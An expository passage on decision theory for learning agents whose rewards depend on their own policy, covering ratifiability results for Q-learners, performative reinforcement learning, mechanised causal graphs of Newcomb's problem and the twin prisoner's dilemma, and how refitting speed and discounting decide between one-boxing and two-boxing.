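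This matters because of a theorem about value-based learners, which choose actions, as Q-learning does, by estimating each action's value in each state. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, the final policy must be ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem assumes that the learner is greedy in the limit, so the chance of its picking an action with a clearly lower estimate shrinks to zero. It also assumes that the estimates are accurate in the limit, meaning that if the policy approaches some final policy, the estimates approach the true action values under that policy.

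Suppose the learner's policy converges to a final policy under which some action is worse than the best action by a gap δ. Because the estimates approach the true values, the learner's estimate for this action eventually stays at least δ/2 below the highest estimate. If the learner is greedy in the limit, its probability of taking the action then falls to zero, so the final policy never takes it. The same argument applies to every inferior action, so the final policy takes only the best actions.

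In the payoff example the gap is 5, so if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, it will take both boxes and earn 5 a round, half of what it could have earned. The accuracy assumption is weak. Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning and two closely related algorithms satisfy it when the learner stores a separate estimate for each action, tries every action infinitely often and reduces its learning rate suitably. The environment must also respond continuously to the policy, meaning that a slight change in the policy changes the rewards and transitions only slightly.

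Continuity also guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists. Freezing the environment in the state that a policy brings about gives an ordinary Markov decision process, which has its own optimal policies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that at least one policy is optimal in the frozen environment that it brings about, which makes it ratifiable.

If a learner does not explore for ever, its final policy need only meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that never randomises meets this condition because it takes only one action, so always taking one box meets it too. An agent that stopped experimenting early enough could therefore one-box for ever, because it would never learn that two-boxing yields 15. Even the weaker condition excludes some optimal policies. In one example, both actions lose reward as the policy moves away from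 an even split, and the first action always earns 1 more than the second. The best policy takes the first action 50.5 per cent of the time, but a learner would leave it because the two actions are not equally good.

Some experiments seem to contradict the theorem, such as the one in which the Q-learners of Krueger and colleagues mostly cooperated. But a Q-learner that had accurate estimates and drew its moves independently at a fixed rate would have found defection better and drifted away from that rate. Either the learners' estimates were still inaccurate or their policies were still changing, and the theorem covers neither case. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that unmodified learning algorithms reach the solution with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem, which is one-boxing. This is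 expected if the predictor forecasts the actual choice with a fixed, high accuracy, because one-boxing then has the higher average payoff. Against a predictor that forecasts the policy's probabilities, the same learner would have no reason to one-box.

### Learners that never settle

The theorem applies only if the policy settles, and sometimes it cannot. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except in a small share ε of rounds, when it tries something else. In the Damascus problem, the only ratifiable policy is to choose between the cities with a fair coin, and the learner never gets near it because it always gives almost all its probability to one city. While it mostly chooses Damascus, it keeps meeting Death there, so its estimate for Damascus falls until Aleppo looks better. It then switches to Aleppo, and the same thing happens there.

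A softmax learner can do better. It gives every action some probability, and more to those with higher estimates. At a high "temperature" it mixes almost evenly, and at a low one it nearly always takes the top action. Bell and colleagues tested it on an asymmetric version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability *x*, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5*x* on average and Damascus 10*x*. The two are equal at *x* = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, averaging about 6.7.

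In the experiment, the temperature at step *n* was *n* raised to the power −α, so a larger α meant faster cooling. Bell and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations for each α that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, where the curve had an unexpected kink. They counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 steps. This test is indirect but sensible, because an agent that always goes to Aleppo earns 5 there. With slow enough cooling, the learner reliably found the right mixture. The kink at α = 0.5 appeared every time, and the paper doesn't explain it.

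Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues' Repellor Problem has three actions arranged in a ring. The reward for each action is the probability that the policy gives to the next action in the ring, plus a bonus. The bonus is zero unless every action has a probability of at least one quarter, and it is larger for actions that the policy takes more often. The only ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of one third, and the average reward for each is then about 2.03. If a learner near this policy starts to favour one action slightly, that action's bonus grows by at least four times as much as the ring part of its reward can fall. The learner's estimate of the action's value rises, and the learner favours it more. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner whose temperature falls to zero will, with probability 1, never settle on a policy in this problem.

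That reward function is unlikely to come up in practice, but the last example from Bell and colleagues is closer to ordinary life. An agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who draws moves with the same probabilities as the agent does, and a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. In five runs with a softmax learner and five with an ε-greedy one, the learners never settled on a policy. The ε-greedy learner played mostly one move for a long spell and then another, and the spells grew longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that such learners cannot settle in this game. A learner that did settle would still do worse than an agent that always plays rock. The only ratifiable policy is the even mixture, which averages −3 per round, while always playing rock draws every round and averages 0.

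They also ask whether the shares of rounds given to each action might settle even when the policy doesn't. If they do settle, and the learner's exploration fades away, all actions that keep a positive share must earn the same amount when played constantly. In the payoff example, constant one-boxing earns 10 and constant two-boxing earns 5, so such a learner can't alternate between them for ever in steady proportions.

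### Stable policies and optimal policies

Researchers who study retraining reached the same distinction in a different way. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies predictions that change what they predict, and treats retraining as a process that moves towards an equilibrium. A model is stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it gives the same model. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends this to agents whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy they deploy. A stable policy earns the most in the environment that results from deploying it, while an optimal policy earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment it produces.

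Stability in this sense is the same condition as ratifiability. Mandal and colleagues mention the earlier work of Bell and colleagues but write that a random response to the policy "doesn't lead to a notion of equilibrium". This seems mistaken, because ratifiability depends only on average rewards, and Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the response is continuous.

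Mandal and colleagues show that the two kinds of policy can differ even with one state and two actions. Suppose a policy takes action *a* with probability θ and action *b* otherwise. For one value of their constant, *a* earns 0.5 − 0.2θ and *b* earns 0.5 + 0.2θ. Since *b* is better whenever θ is above zero, always taking *b* is stable and earns 0.5. A policy that takes *a* a quarter of the time earns 0.525. The gap is small because the environment responds weakly. In the payoff example, the gap is 5 out of a possible 10.

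Their main result is that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the learner's objective includes a penalty strong enough to outweigh the environment's sensitivity to the policy. An engineer who retrains an agent on fresh data until the policy stops changing could easily mistake this for success, but the policy might be the worst one available.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, note that the follow-up papers also aimed at stable policies, and they propose a method that looks for the optimal one. It takes two policies on opposite sides of the current one, compares their values in the environments they each produce, and moves towards the one with the higher value. In the payoff example, policies with *p* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.6 earn 7 and 8, so the comparison favours a higher *p*. Chen and Huang guarantee convergence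 to the optimum only if a bonus for random behaviour is strong relative to the environment's response, so the guarantee suits mildly reactive environments. The bonus also makes the target somewhat different from plain reward. An engineer would also have to let the environment adjust to each trial policy before measuring it.

A learner can also score policies directly, as in the work of Aryal and colleagues. Their agent works out what each candidate value of *p* would earn and follows the best. They tested it against a predictor of accuracy *a* that reads the policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*(2*a* − 1) + (1 − *a*). At *a* = 1 this is *p*, and at *a* = 0.5 it is one half whatever the agent does. With 10 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, their agent takes one box when the accuracy is above 0.55. With the payoffs used here, moving from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1 loses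 5 and gains 10(2*a* − 1), so the threshold is 0.75. They report that the same approach finds the best policies in the Damascus problems.

The agent that Aryal and colleagues tested one-boxed because it scored policies instead of actions. They present its one-boxing as a success for infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent that cannot assign probabilities to its hypotheses plans for the worst case among them. But the agent was told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to plan for. An agent that had to discover how the predictor worked would face a harder problem.

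### How common these situations are

Policy dependence may be common beyond the examples so far, which involve a predictor or a large fleet. Nate Soares, a researcher who has written on decision theory for AI systems, argues that most decisions people make around other people are Newcomblike. People constantly reveal how they make decisions through facial expressions, tone of voice, posture and habit, and others act on that information. When Soares needed the approval of several team leads at Google, he pitched the same project differently to each, based on what he thought would persuade them. He was acting on a forecast of each lead's decision, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem.

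He illustrates the argument with a job interview. A confident candidate gets the job, worth $100,000, whether she then acts boldly or timidly. A shy one doesn't get it, and she loses $10 if she acts boldly, because the interviewers laugh at her. Acting timidly is therefore never worse and sometimes better. But a candidate who knows that she will act timidly walks in looking shy, so she gets nothing even though she reasoned correctly about her action. One who has settled on boldness walks in looking confident and gets the job.

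A reader objected that this argument proves too much, because interviewers might be reading a trait that affects both the candidate's manner and her behaviour, as the potassium deficiency affected both Cheryl's eating the banana and her migraine. Choosing to act boldly would then not change her manner. The argument works only if a person who was going to act differently would also have given different signals, and Soares amended his text to include this condition. The claim that such cases are the norm then depends on how people's dispositions show in their signals, which his examples make plausible but do not measure.

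Soares's examples also involve a source of information that a refitted model often lacks. The interviewer sees the candidate's face before the candidate has done anything, whereas a network refitted to a log of choices has no information about the agent except those choices. People do much of their judging as the interviewer does. This is a reason to expect policy dependence where an agent deals with people who know it well, but a weaker reason to expect it from a model refitted to a log.

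### Whether a longer diagram gives the same result

The drivers in the car example fall between these two cases. They learned how the cars behave partly by meeting earlier ones, so a diagram that includes those encounters can show how the drivers' behaviour came to depend on the policy.

If the maker keeps *p* fixed, the average reward approaches 5 + 5*p*, as it did with the predictor that copies the last choice, so the longer diagram reproduces the whole value function of the policy-dependent model. The longer diagram also includes each choice's later effects, which the one-step model can't attribute to that choice. Bell and colleagues normally set the discount factor to zero in problems with one state, so their examples give later rounds no weight. A defender of the causal account can say that two-boxing is "always the better action" only because the model leaves out the later effects that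 give the agent a reason to one-box.

This reply is right about an agent that knows how its environment works, but not about every patient learner. A Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.9 might face the predictor that copies its last choice and treat every round as the same state. It would then add the same estimate of future reward after either action. If it chose independently each round with a fixed probability, it would still value two-boxing higher by exactly 5. Its estimates would reflect the later gain only if its description of the state included the forecast or its own last choice. For a learner without that information, the policy-dependent model describes its experience well, even though every influence takes time.

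The policy-dependent model still leaves out the time the environment takes to adjust, so it misses the brief gain an agent with a record of one-boxing makes when it switches to two-boxing. For the same reason, a car maker that measured results just after a release would overestimate the release's lasting performance. Rank and colleagues criticise earlier models of policy-dependent environments on this ground, since users learn gradually and do not start afresh after every update. In their model, a number below 1 measures how strongly the environment depends on its previous state. Their upper bound on the number of retraining rounds a simple method needs is five to six times as high when this number is 0.9 as when it is 0.5.

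The one-step model also leaves out how facts about the policy reach the environment, and it lets the environment react to any difference between two policies. Suppose two versions of a car's software have behaved identically in every situation so far and differ only at a kind of junction that no car has yet reached. Drivers who learn only from encounters can't treat the two versions differently, and neither can a model fitted to recorded behaviour. A Newcomblike decision process allows the environment to treat them differently. This makes sense if something examines the agent itself. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, studies environments of this kind, which can simulate the agent and base their outputs on what it would do in hypothetical situations.

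For a model that depends only on recorded actions, "the reward depends on the policy" is shorthand for saying that the policy affects the reward through those actions. The shorthand is a good approximation when the record is large. From 1,000 recorded choices under a fair coin, an estimate of *p* is typically off by less than two percentage points, so the policy almost completely determines the forecast. The maker of a fleet loses little by using the shorthand, as long as the policy stays fixed for long enough.

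The shorthand is literally true when information about the policy reaches the environment other than through past actions. Bell and colleagues mention that drivers may have read about the cars as well as met them. If a newspaper describes the software before the first car is sold, drivers' expectations depend on the policy before any car has acted. This influence is still causal and runs forward in time, but a diagram with arrows only from past actions can't represent it. The diagram needs the policy as a variable, with an arrow to the drivers' expectations that does not pass through the actions.

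## The view that a causal diagram suffices once the policy is a variable in it

A position between the two above holds that the reward's dependence on the policy is ordinary causation. A causal diagram can then represent all of it, provided that the diagram includes the policy as a variable and one can intervene on the policy as well as on the action. MacDermott and colleagues use such diagrams, known as mechanised causal graphs, to compare decision theories. They adapted the idea from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), which developed it for games between several agents.

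### Building the graph

A causal diagram of Newcomb's problem has a decision D, a forecast F and a reward U, with arrows from D and F to U. D and F are correlated although neither causes the other, so the earlier diagram needed an extra variable for the agent's predisposition.

A mechanised graph handles such correlations in general by giving every variable a parent that holds the rule governing it. The policy, Π, sets the probability of each decision. The predictor's rule, M, sets the probability of each forecast. The rule for the reward is the payoff table, which never changes here, so the graph can omit it. The last step is an arrow from Π to M, because the predictor bases its forecasts on how the agent decides. The policy then affects the reward along two paths:

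Π → D → U

Π → M → F → U

Every arrow is causal and the graph has no loop. MacDermott and colleagues recommend always letting forecasts depend on the policy and not on the decision, because an agent that sees the forecast before choosing could take one box when the forecast is two-boxing and both boxes when it is one-boxing. No forecast of its decision could then be right. A predictor can still forecast what the policy would do on seeing a favourable forecast, without creating a loop.

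### Three expected utilities

Suppose the agent's policy is either always to take one box or always to take both, and the agent gives each a probability of one half. The predictor forecasts the policy's choice with 90 per cent accuracy. Three decision theories then evaluate the payoff example differently.

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal: set the decision from outside | 5 | 10 |
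| Evidential: condition on the decision | 9 | 6 |
| Functional: set the policy from outside | 9 | 6 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by E[U | do(D = d)], which cuts the arrow from Π to D. The forecast is favourable with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whatever the agent does, so taking one box is worth 5 and taking both is worth 10.

Evidential decision theory uses E[U | D = d] and keeps every arrow in the diagram. Taking one box shows that the agent has the one-boxing policy, and under that policy the forecast is favourable with probability 0.9. If the agent takes both boxes, that probability is 0.1, so the agent expects 1 from the forecast plus a certain 5.

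Functional decision theory uses E[U | do(Π = π)]. Setting the policy changes the decision along one path and the forecast along the other. The results match the evidential ones because each policy here always leads to one particular decision, and that decision fully reveals the policy.

Conditioning on the decision and intervening on the policy can give different values when the policy is random. An agent that knows it is following a fair coin against the predictor that Bell and colleagues study expects 5 from taking one box and 10 from taking both, whether it conditions on its decision or intervenes on it. Intervening on the policy gives the earlier average of 5 + 5*p*, where *p* is the probability of taking one box. We can therefore use the graph to calculate both the value of each action under a fixed policy and the value of each policy. The action values favour two-boxing and the policy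 values favour one-boxing, because they come from interventions at different points in the graph.

Under functional decision theory, the agent also ignores what it has observed when it chooses a policy, which MacDermott and colleagues call updatelessness. Suppose a predictor forecasts, with 90 per cent accuracy, what the agent would do on seeing a favourable forecast, and the agent sees the forecast before choosing. Taking both boxes is then worth 5 more, so causal and evidential decision theorists both do it. The predictor usually foresees this, so they average 6. A policy of taking one box after a favourable forecast and both after an unfavourable one averages 9.5. Either theorist would commit to this policy before the forecast, but an agent that chooses its policy without conditioning on the forecast would follow it without having to commit.

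### How much the policy affects the forecast

A predictor can be accurate even if there is no arrow from Π to M. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses a similar graph in which the agent's decision theory affects the prediction. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to adopt one theory through education, and compares the average results. Let Δ be how much teaching causal instead of evidential decision theory raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast. With the payoffs used here, causal decision theory gains 5 from the extra box and loses 10Δ from worse forecasts, so it does better only if Δ is below one half. In the example above, Δ is 0.8, so causal decision theory does worse by 3.

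Δ could also be zero. A predictor that relies only on age, sex and education might do well in the existing population, but its forecasts would not change if the policy-maker taught everyone to decide differently. A refitted model falls between these cases because its Δ is zero immediately after a policy changes and rises as engineers refit the model to the new behaviour.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, agrees that causal reasoning is enough but intervenes on the action rather than the policy. He argues that realistic predictors would use statistical patterns among people, and that a person facing such a predictor should take both boxes. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor that simulates the person's thoughts, because the person could then be the simulation, whose choice causes the forecast.

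Neal also rejects the idea that a decision is already settled before the forecast, since people can reconsider and reach a new conclusion. This is a good objection to treating a person's policy as fixed at the time of examination. It is a weaker objection in the case of a trained network whose parameters stay the same between updates, because any reconsidering the network does is produced by its existing policy.

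### Adding a refitted model

When engineers fit the predictor to the agent's behaviour, M is the set of the model's parameters. Refitting produces the arrow from Π to M, and it takes time, so each round needs its own copy of the variables, as in the unrolled diagram:

policy (*t*) → action (*t*) → reward (*t*)

policy (*t*) → model (*t* + 1) → forecast (*t* + 1) → reward (*t* + 1)

The arrow from the policy to the next model may be shorthand for the path through recorded actions, or it may be a separate influence. Which one it is, and how the model uses its record, determine whether intervening on one action gives the same answer as intervening on the policy.

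Suppose 101 cars share a policy of taking both boxes, and each makes one choice per round. The next model forecasts one-boxing with probability equal to the share of one-boxing choices in the record. If an engineer makes one car take one box, that car loses 5. Each car's chance of a favourable forecast in the next round then rises by 1/101, which adds 10 to the fleet's expected total. Changing the policy for a whole round multiplies both the loss and the gain by 101. Each one-boxing choice is therefore worth −5 + 10γ to the fleet under either intervention, as it was with the predictor that repeats the last choice. A car that counted only its own later reward would put the gain at 10γ/101 and take both boxes.

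If the model instead forecasts whichever choice was more common in the record, the answers differ. Changing one car's choice loses 5 and does not change the forecast. Changing the policy for one round loses 505 in that round and gains 1,010 in the next, a net gain of 404 at γ = 0.9. An engineer who tested one action at a time would find no reason to change any of them.

Intervening on all 101 actions together in the unrolled diagram also gives 404, so this result does not refute the diagram. The diagram also allows a better plan, which is to one-box only 51 times. That majority is enough to change the forecast and gives up only 255, so the net gain is 654.

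The diagram needs the policy variable when the policy has an effect that doesn't go through the actions, as with the newspaper report about the cars. Suppose engineers build the next model by reading the cars' software, and a remote operator overrides all 101 cars so that they take one box. The software still contains the two-boxing policy, so the next forecast is unfavourable. Changing the software would have made it favourable.

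### Interventions before and after others adapt

The effect of intervening on a policy can depend on whether other agents can adapt to the change. Hammond and colleagues distinguish "pre-policy" interventions, which happen before the agents in a game settle on their policies, from "post-policy" ones, which happen afterwards, when the others can no longer adapt.

In the payoff example, an agent that switches to taking both boxes after a long record of one-boxing earns 15 until the next refit (the post-policy result) and 5 afterwards (the pre-policy result). An agent with a record of two-boxing that switches to one-boxing earns 0 if the model is already fixed and 10 if the model can adapt. These are the four entries in the payoff table. Each refit replaces the post-policy result with the pre-policy one, and the lag is the time this takes.

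Real environments often adapt only partly. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the distinction to interventions that only some agents know about. Its method groups agents by which interventions they can see, works out the policies of the least informed group, fixes them, then applies the next intervention and continues with the next group. An environment with many separate predictors fits this description if engineers have refitted only some of them. If a share *v* of the predictors have adapted to an agent's switch from one box to both, the agent averages 15 − 10*v*, or 13 when a fifth have adapted. A car maker that measured its new software at that point would get a favourable result.

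Mechanised games also allow loops that ordinary causal diagrams exclude. The agent's policy Π may depend on the model M it faces, while M depends on Π, so arrows run both ways between them. Hammond and colleagues treat the solutions of such a loop as the game's equilibria. If the agent always chooses the best reply to a fixed model, the only solution in the payoff example is the ratifiable policy of always taking both boxes. Setting Π from outside cuts the arrow from M to Π, and setting it to one-boxing gives a payoff of 10 once the model adapts.

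Mishra and colleagues represent commitment in the same way. In their example, one player's first option is better than her second whatever the other player does, and she gets 2 in equilibrium. If she visibly commits to the second option, the other player changes his reply and she gets 3. A developer who fixes a policy and then waits for the environment to respond is making this kind of commitment. The graph shows what the developer can gain from it, but it doesn't show that a learning agent will reach that policy without help.

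### Decisions in sequence

An agent facing a refitted model makes many decisions, and its plans for later ones may themselves be evidence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies an agent whose environment has a hidden state. This state contains information about the agent that the agent cannot see, and it influences both the agent's actions and its observations.

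Evidential decision theory has two versions in this setting. An action-evidential agent predicts its next observation by conditioning on its history and its next action. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on everything it plans to do afterwards. The paper illustrates the difference with a parasite that makes people more likely to pet kittens. The payoffs are −4 for seeing a doctor who tests for the parasite and removes it, −10 for illness, and +1 for petting a kitten. A policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kittens, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent doesn't count the plan as evidence until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

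A similar difference can arise when a new agent inherits a model fitted to its predecessor. Suppose the agent gets 10 if the inherited forecast is favourable, but can sell this prospect for a sure 7 before it faces models refitted to its own choices. It thinks the forecast is as likely to be favourable as not, but believes that nine in ten agents that later one-box inherited a favourable one. If it plans to one-box later, a policy-evidential agent values the prospect at 9 and keeps it. An action-evidential agent values it at 5 and sells, assuming that selling is not itself evidence about the forecast. A causal agent also sells. The policy-evidential agent's choice depends on the correlation it believes in. If it would one-box later whatever it inherited, because one-boxing earns more against a refitted model, its plan is no evidence about the inherited forecast.

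Causal decision theory has only one sequential version, because Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction of the next observation as intervening on the next action alone. This seems to conflict with the mechanised graph, where intervening on Π and on D gives different results. But in the 2015 paper, setting a policy means setting each action in turn, like the operator who overrides every car. No variable represents the policy itself, so the environment can respond to it only through the actions.

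The paper also shows when a causal agent would want to change its policy. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, an agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs only if it can do so before the prediction. In the payoff example, the contract costs 3 and the fine must exceed 5. If the predictor is reliable, the agent then earns 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 5. An agent facing a refitted model has a similar opportunity before each refit, if whoever fits the model can see the contract.

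### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows that people do not always agree on what changing a policy changes, although the graphs so far assume they do. In this game, an agent plays once against an opponent that runs identical code, and the two cannot communicate. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses payoffs one fifth of those in the payoff example, with cooperation again in place of one-boxing and the twin's move in place of the forecast.

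MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs of this game. In the physical graph, the shared code is a common cause of both players' policies. Intervening on the agent's policy changes only what its own copy of the code does, so defecting earns 5 more whatever the twin does, and the agent should defect. In the logical graph, intervening on the policy changes what the code does wherever it runs, so an arrow leads from the agent's policy to the twin's. Cooperating then earns 10 and defecting earns 5.

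Intervening on the policy instead of the action is therefore not enough to produce cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma. A causal decision theorist who chooses policies will one-box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor physically responds to the policy, but will still defect against the twin. Functional decision theory cooperates because it uses the logical graph. But drawing that graph requires first deciding whether changing the agent's policy changes the twin's, so the graph cannot settle that question.

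The timing of a developer's change often determines its effects. Soares and Fallenstein observe that someone who can change the agent's code after copying it but before the game should make it defect, while someone writing the code for both players should make it cooperate. Both are ordinary physical interventions. Similarly, updating a fleet's shared parameters before deployment changes every car, while altering one car's software on the road changes only that car.

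The dispute concerns the agent's own choice. Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal agent that can modify itself before and after someone copies it. Before the copying, it would change itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change. If it misses this chance, it will refuse to make the same change afterwards, because it then treats the other copy as independent. Its preferences are the same at both times. They take this as evidence that causal decision theory is a poor standard for the agent's choices. Neal argues instead that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is correct under the usual assumptions about what the players want.

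MacDermott and colleagues also concede that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to measure the effects of a logical intervention. An experimenter can measure the effects of a physical intervention on a policy by assigning policies at random, just as with actions. For logical interventions, they suggest conditioning on the policy as a probable substitute, which needs no experiment and also gives 10 for cooperating with a twin and 5 for defecting.

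### Whether an action or a policy can be one node

Soares and Fallenstein also question causal decision theory's use of a single node in a graph to represent the agent's action. A detailed description of a computer contains transistors but no basic object called "the action". Identifying the parts that make up the action is hard, and harder still if the agent runs on several machines. They also worry that a graph without the hardware could miss side effects and recommend the wrong choice, for example if some choices need more computation than others and the machine may overheat.

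Mechanised graphs offer a partial reply. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model needs a way to intervene on each variable and a way to measure it, so a node doesn't have to be a basic part of the world. For a trained network, engineers can intervene on the policy by replacing its parameters and measure it by sampling its outputs. The graph can also include overheating if it has a variable for temperature and an arrow from the policy to the rule that governs temperature. Because this arrow bypasses the action, the graph can distinguish two policies that choose the same action after different amounts of computation.

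But the policy node raises the boundary problem again. Soares and Fallenstein note that a logical graph must identify every copy of an algorithm, including versions in another programming language, and must also cover imperfect imitators. If an opponent does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, cooperating earns 8 on average in the payoff example and defecting earns 7. An agent that knows this rule can calculate these payoffs, but Soares and Fallenstein know of no general method for building the graph from a description of the two programs.

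Engineers who know which machines load a set of parameters avoid most of this difficulty, but an experiment on policies must still use a separate predictive model for each policy. Suppose a car maker gives half its cars a one-boxing policy and half a two-boxing policy, then fits one model to all of them, which forecasts one-boxing as often as it occurs in the record. Every car then gets a favourable forecast half the time, so the one-boxing cars average 5 and the two-boxing cars 10. If each group has its own refitted model, the one-boxing cars average 10 and the two-boxing cars 5.

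## How refitting speed and discounting change the best action

An engineer who compares policies by what they earn once the model has settled will choose one-boxing in the payoff example, because it earns 10 a round and two-boxing earns 5. An agent that adds up the delayed effects of each choice may two-box instead. Against the predictor that copies the last choice, it one-boxes only when its discount factor γ is above one half. Most refitted models respond more gradually, because any one choice is a small part of the data. The threshold then depends on how fast the model adjusts.

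### A predictor that adjusts gradually

Suppose the predictor keeps an estimate *q* of how often the agent one-boxes, and forecasts one-boxing with probability *q*. After each round the estimate moves a fraction η of the way towards the latest choice, which counts as 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing:

*q*(*t* + 1) = (1 − η) × *q*(*t*) + η × choice(*t*)

At η = 1 the predictor copies the last choice. At η = 0.1 its new estimate is one tenth the latest choice and nine tenths the old estimate.

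One-boxing once, instead of two-boxing, costs the agent 5 now. It raises the next estimate by η, which adds 10η to the expected reward in the next round. A share 1 − η of that increase survives into the round after, where it adds 10η(1 − η), and so on. Discounting each of these gains gives a geometric series:

10ηγ + 10ηγ²(1 − η) + 10ηγ³(1 − η)² + … = 10ηγ / (1 − γ(1 − η))

One-boxing wins when the sum is more than 5, which simplifies to η > (1 − γ)/γ. For γ = 0.9 the threshold is 1/9, or about 0.11. The sum is 4.74 when η = 0.1, so two-boxing wins, and 6.43 when η = 0.2, so one-boxing wins.

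Neither the cost nor the gain depends on the current estimate or on the agent's other choices. One-boxing is therefore worth it in every round or in none, so a small change in η can move the agent from never one-boxing to always doing so.

Under this threshold, the agent should one-box when the total weight it gives to later rounds exceeds the average number of rounds before a choice takes effect. The weight is γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), or 9 rounds' worth at γ = 0.9. The average delay is 1/η, or 10 rounds at η = 0.1. The table shows the gain from one-boxing once, to compare with the cost of 5.

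| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 9.00 | 9.90 | 9.99 |
| η = 0.2 | 6.43 | 9.52 | 9.95 |
| η = 0.1 | 4.74 | 9.08 | 9.90 |
| η = 0.01 | 0.83 | 4.97 | 9.09 |

As γ approaches 1, the gain approaches 10η/η = 10 for any positive η. The net value of each one-boxing choice then approaches 10 − 5 = 5, which is the difference between the settled rewards of the two policies. For a patient agent, the unrolled causal model therefore gives the same answer as comparing the policies, without an arrow from the policy to the forecast.

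For a less patient agent the two answers can conflict, and then the causal sum is the better guide. If γ = 0.9, η = 0.1 and the predictor starts out forecasting two-boxing, always taking both boxes has a discounted total of 50. Always taking one box totals only 47.4, because the agent earns little while the predictor's estimate climbs. Using only the settled rewards leaves out this climb and gives 100 for one-boxing against 50 for two-boxing. A company that plans to run the agent for years would probably not discount this steeply, and it would then be right to prefer one-boxing.

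The numbers γ and η both depend on how long a round lasts. If rounds are very short, and the agent discounts at a rate ρ per day while the model closes the gap at a rate *h* per day, the gain becomes 10*h*/(*h* + ρ). The agent should therefore one-box exactly when the model adjusts faster than the agent discounts. For example, an agent that discounts by 1 per cent a day should one-box against a model that closes 2 per cent of the gap a day, even though that model takes about five weeks to close half the gap.

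### Pooling choices before a refit

Engineers usually fit a model to many choices at once. Suppose they refit the predictor after every round, and its predicted probability of one-boxing is the share of one-boxing among the last *K* choices. One choice changes that share by 1/*K*, but it affects the forecast for *K* rounds. Without discounting, the two effects cancel, and one-boxing once adds *K* × 10/*K* = 10 over those rounds, as before.

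With discounting, the gain is (10/*K*)(γ + γ² + … + γ^*K*). At γ = 0.9, it is 5.86 for a window of 10 choices, 5.16 for 13 and 4.96 for 14. This agent therefore takes both boxes when the window is longer than 13 choices.

The result changes if the engineers refit only once every *K* rounds, using the choices made since the last refit. Each choice still has 1/*K* of the influence for *K* rounds, but the influence begins only at the next refit. For *K* = 10 and γ = 0.9, one-boxing gains 5.86 in the last round before a refit, 5.28 in the round before that, 4.75 one round earlier and 2.27 in the first round of the batch. An agent that knows the timetable takes both boxes eight times and then one box twice, averaging 6 a round. If it doesn't know when the refits happen, its expected gain from one-boxing is the average over the ten positions, 3.82, so it takes both boxes every time.

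Engineers may also fit the predictor to the whole log. Each new choice then changes the model less as the log grows, because the *n*th choice is only 1/*n* of the data when it enters. At γ = 0.9 one-boxing is worth 23 in the first round, 5.27 in the eleventh and 4.95 in the twelfth. The best plan is to one-box for eleven rounds and take both boxes from then on. The share of one-boxing in the log falls slowly, and in round 22 the forecast is still favourable about half the time. No policy with a fixed probability of one-boxing does as well, so a search limited to such policies would miss this plan.

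Some designers want the opposite of a one-boxing agent. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a party that learns from an agent's reactions, such as a seller who learns to set prices from what a customer buys. A customer who thinks ahead might refuse a price he would accept otherwise, to get a lower one later. The seller would prefer him to act on his immediate interest, because then his purchases show what he is willing to pay.

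Their remedy is to make the learner slower. If the learner sees each action only after *D* rounds, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an agent with discount factor γ will give up at most γ^*D*/(1 − γ) in the present round to influence later rounds. The bound holds for any learning rule, because it assumes that an action could change every later payoff completely. In the payoff example the forecast changes the reward by at most 10, so the bound is 10γ^*D*/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 it falls below the payoff that one-boxing gives up once *D* reaches 29. Against the predictor that copies one earlier choice, a delay of seven rounds is enough.

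Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that designing a learner that works in batches is equivalent to designing one with delayed feedback, which fits the batch calculation above. The simplest way to handle the delay is to run *D* copies of the learning algorithm in parallel, but the losses from not yet knowing the best strategy can then be *D* times as large. In several settings, they replace this *D*-fold increase with an added loss proportional to 1/(1 − γ).

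### Update rates and leadership

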